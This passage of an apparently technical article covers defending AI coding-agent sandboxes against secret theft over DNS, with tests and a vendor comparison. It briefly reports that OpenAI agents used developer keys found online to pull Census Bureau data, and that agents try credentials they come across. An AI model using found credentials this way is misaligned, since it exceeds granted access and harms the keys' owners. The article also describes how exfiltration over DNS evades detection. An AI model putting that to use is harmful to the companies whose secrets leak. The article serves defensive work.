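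Any network rule can fail, so it helps to limit what a leak could expose. The most effective step is to keep secrets out of the sandbox. Haryati and Zychlinski advise against putting them in an agent's environment variables. A proxy outside the machine can instead add them to approved requests, as Anthropic's proxy does for network secrets.

Some tools need their own credential, which should be short-lived. In the Nx attack, GitHub tokens with a one-hour lifetime would have expired before the attackers began the second leak. But an attacker who collects secrets automatically can also use them automatically within seconds, so the credential also needs narrow permissions.

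The credential's permissions limit what a thief can do in those seconds. A build that only downloads test data needs permission to read just one bucket, so a thief who steals its credential should be able to copy the test data and nothing else.

Decoy secrets, also called canary tokens, can reveal a theft but don't reduce the damage. A decoy looks like a real API key but gives access to nothing, and no legitimate program uses it. Haryati and Zychlinski describe two ways a decoy can raise an alarm. The service that issued the key can report any attempt to log in with it, however the key leaked. The company's resolver can also search DNS queries for the decoy's text, which could catch the leak as it happens.

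The login alarm is easier to get right than a search for the decoy in DNS queries, because the resolver has to recognise the decoy in encoded form. Base32 turns each group of five bytes into eight characters, so the same decoy can produce five different strings, depending on where in a group it begins. The search must also ignore capitalisation and the dots between labels. It will miss a decoy that the attacker has encrypted or split across several queries.

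Haryati and Zychlinski expect almost no false alarms from attempts to log in with a decoy credential. That may be optimistic for coding agents, which sometimes try credentials they come across. TechSpot reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents used developer keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. An agent might likewise try a decoy it finds in a project's settings file, even if nobody has attacked the agent. The owner would still want to know about the attempt, but should investigate before concluding that data has left the company.

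An alarm also can't undo a leak of the real keys stored beside the decoy. If the decoy appears in a DNS query or a login attempt from outside, the company should replace every secret the sandbox could read.

### Testing the policy after each deployment

A DNS policy can be written correctly and still have no effect. InsiderLLM found that one Linux setting meant to cut off a program's network access let everything through, without an error message, when used in an ordinary user's account. A working policy can also stop working, as happened when a new deployment reopened the channel in Claude's sandbox. The operator should therefore repeat a harmless lookup test after every deployment.

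Mikhalev tested a private Amazon network that ran a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs containers. Each lookup that should fail was paired with one that should work, because otherwise a container with no working network would also pass. Mikhalev tested the containers and the machine underneath them separately, since the two can use different resolvers, and also tried to contact a public resolver directly.

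On October 21, 2026, Mikhalev ran these tests with the DNS firewall turned off to confirm that they would catch an open channel. The lookups of example.com succeeded, and the tests correctly reported a failure.

For the build with two approved names, a short set of lookups would cover the main mistakes:

| Test from inside the sandbox | Correct result | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
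| Look up each approved name | An address | The network is down or the list is wrong |
| Look up a new random name under the company's test domain | Refusal, and nothing in that domain's log | The resolver forwards unapproved names |
| Look up a made-up name under npmjs.org | Refusal by the company's resolver | Someone has approved a wildcard |
| Look up a name that only ends in the same letters, such as notnpmjs.org | Refusal by the company's resolver | The rule does not match whole labels |
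| Send a query directly to a public resolver | No answer | Code can avoid the company's resolver |

To judge these results, the tester has to check the company's resolver log to see which server gave the answer, because the error message inside the sandbox doesn't show this. An unrestricted resolver would also report that a made-up name under npmjs.org doesn't exist, but only after sending the name to npm's name servers.

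The sandbox's own report can be wrong about whether data got out. In Haryati and Zychlinski's experiments, a program once reported that it had sent data when the resolver had refused the query, and another time gave no sign of success although the data had arrived. They relied on the resolver's log in both cases.

An automatic check of the configuration can catch some mistakes before deployment. The check in Mikhalev's project rejects any change that adds a route to the internet. A similar check could reject a wildcard in the DNS allowlist unless a named person has approved it. A configuration check can't replace the lookup test, because the network may not behave as configured.

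### DNS controls in current products

Vendors differ in how much they document about DNS and how much control they give customers. The table combines their published descriptions with outside tests from 2026:

| Product | DNS control | What the customer still needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox on a developer's machine | The proxy looks up approved names; the operating system blocks direct lookups | Whether the sandbox is on, and which commands run outside it |
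| Docker's sandboxes | A proxy on the user's machine handles TCP traffic; Docker blocks other protocols by default, which should include ordinary DNS queries | Which domains the chosen preset allows |
| Vercel's sandboxes | A filter outside the virtual machine covers DNS | Whether Vercel has fixed the filtering flaw that AIR reported in October |
| Codex on a developer's machine | Commands have no network access by default | What happens to lookups after the user allows network access |
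| Amazon's code interpreter, sandbox mode | The resolver has refused public names outside AWS since April | Access to other people's S3 storage |
| Amazon's code interpreter, VPC mode | The customer can add a DNS firewall | Whether anyone has added it |
| Claude's chat sandbox | Anthropic's help page does not mention DNS | Whether the channel that reopened by May is closed |
| Cloud versions of Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Jules, Cursor and Devin | The pages on network settings do not explain what happens to unapproved names | Whether such lookups leave the machine |

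Customers have the most control over DNS in Amazon's VPC mode, where they can write the list of domain names themselves, but they have to know they need one. Claude Code's local sandbox requires less knowledge because its domain allowlist already covers DNS lookups.

Customers of cloud-hosted coding agents normally can't replace the vendor's resolver and may not be able to read its logs. They can ask the vendor whether a lookup of an unapproved name ever reaches a public name server. An assurance that all unapproved domains are blocked isn't enough, since it may be true only of web requests, as it was in Claude's chat sandbox. A customer who gets no clear answer can have the agent run the random-name test.
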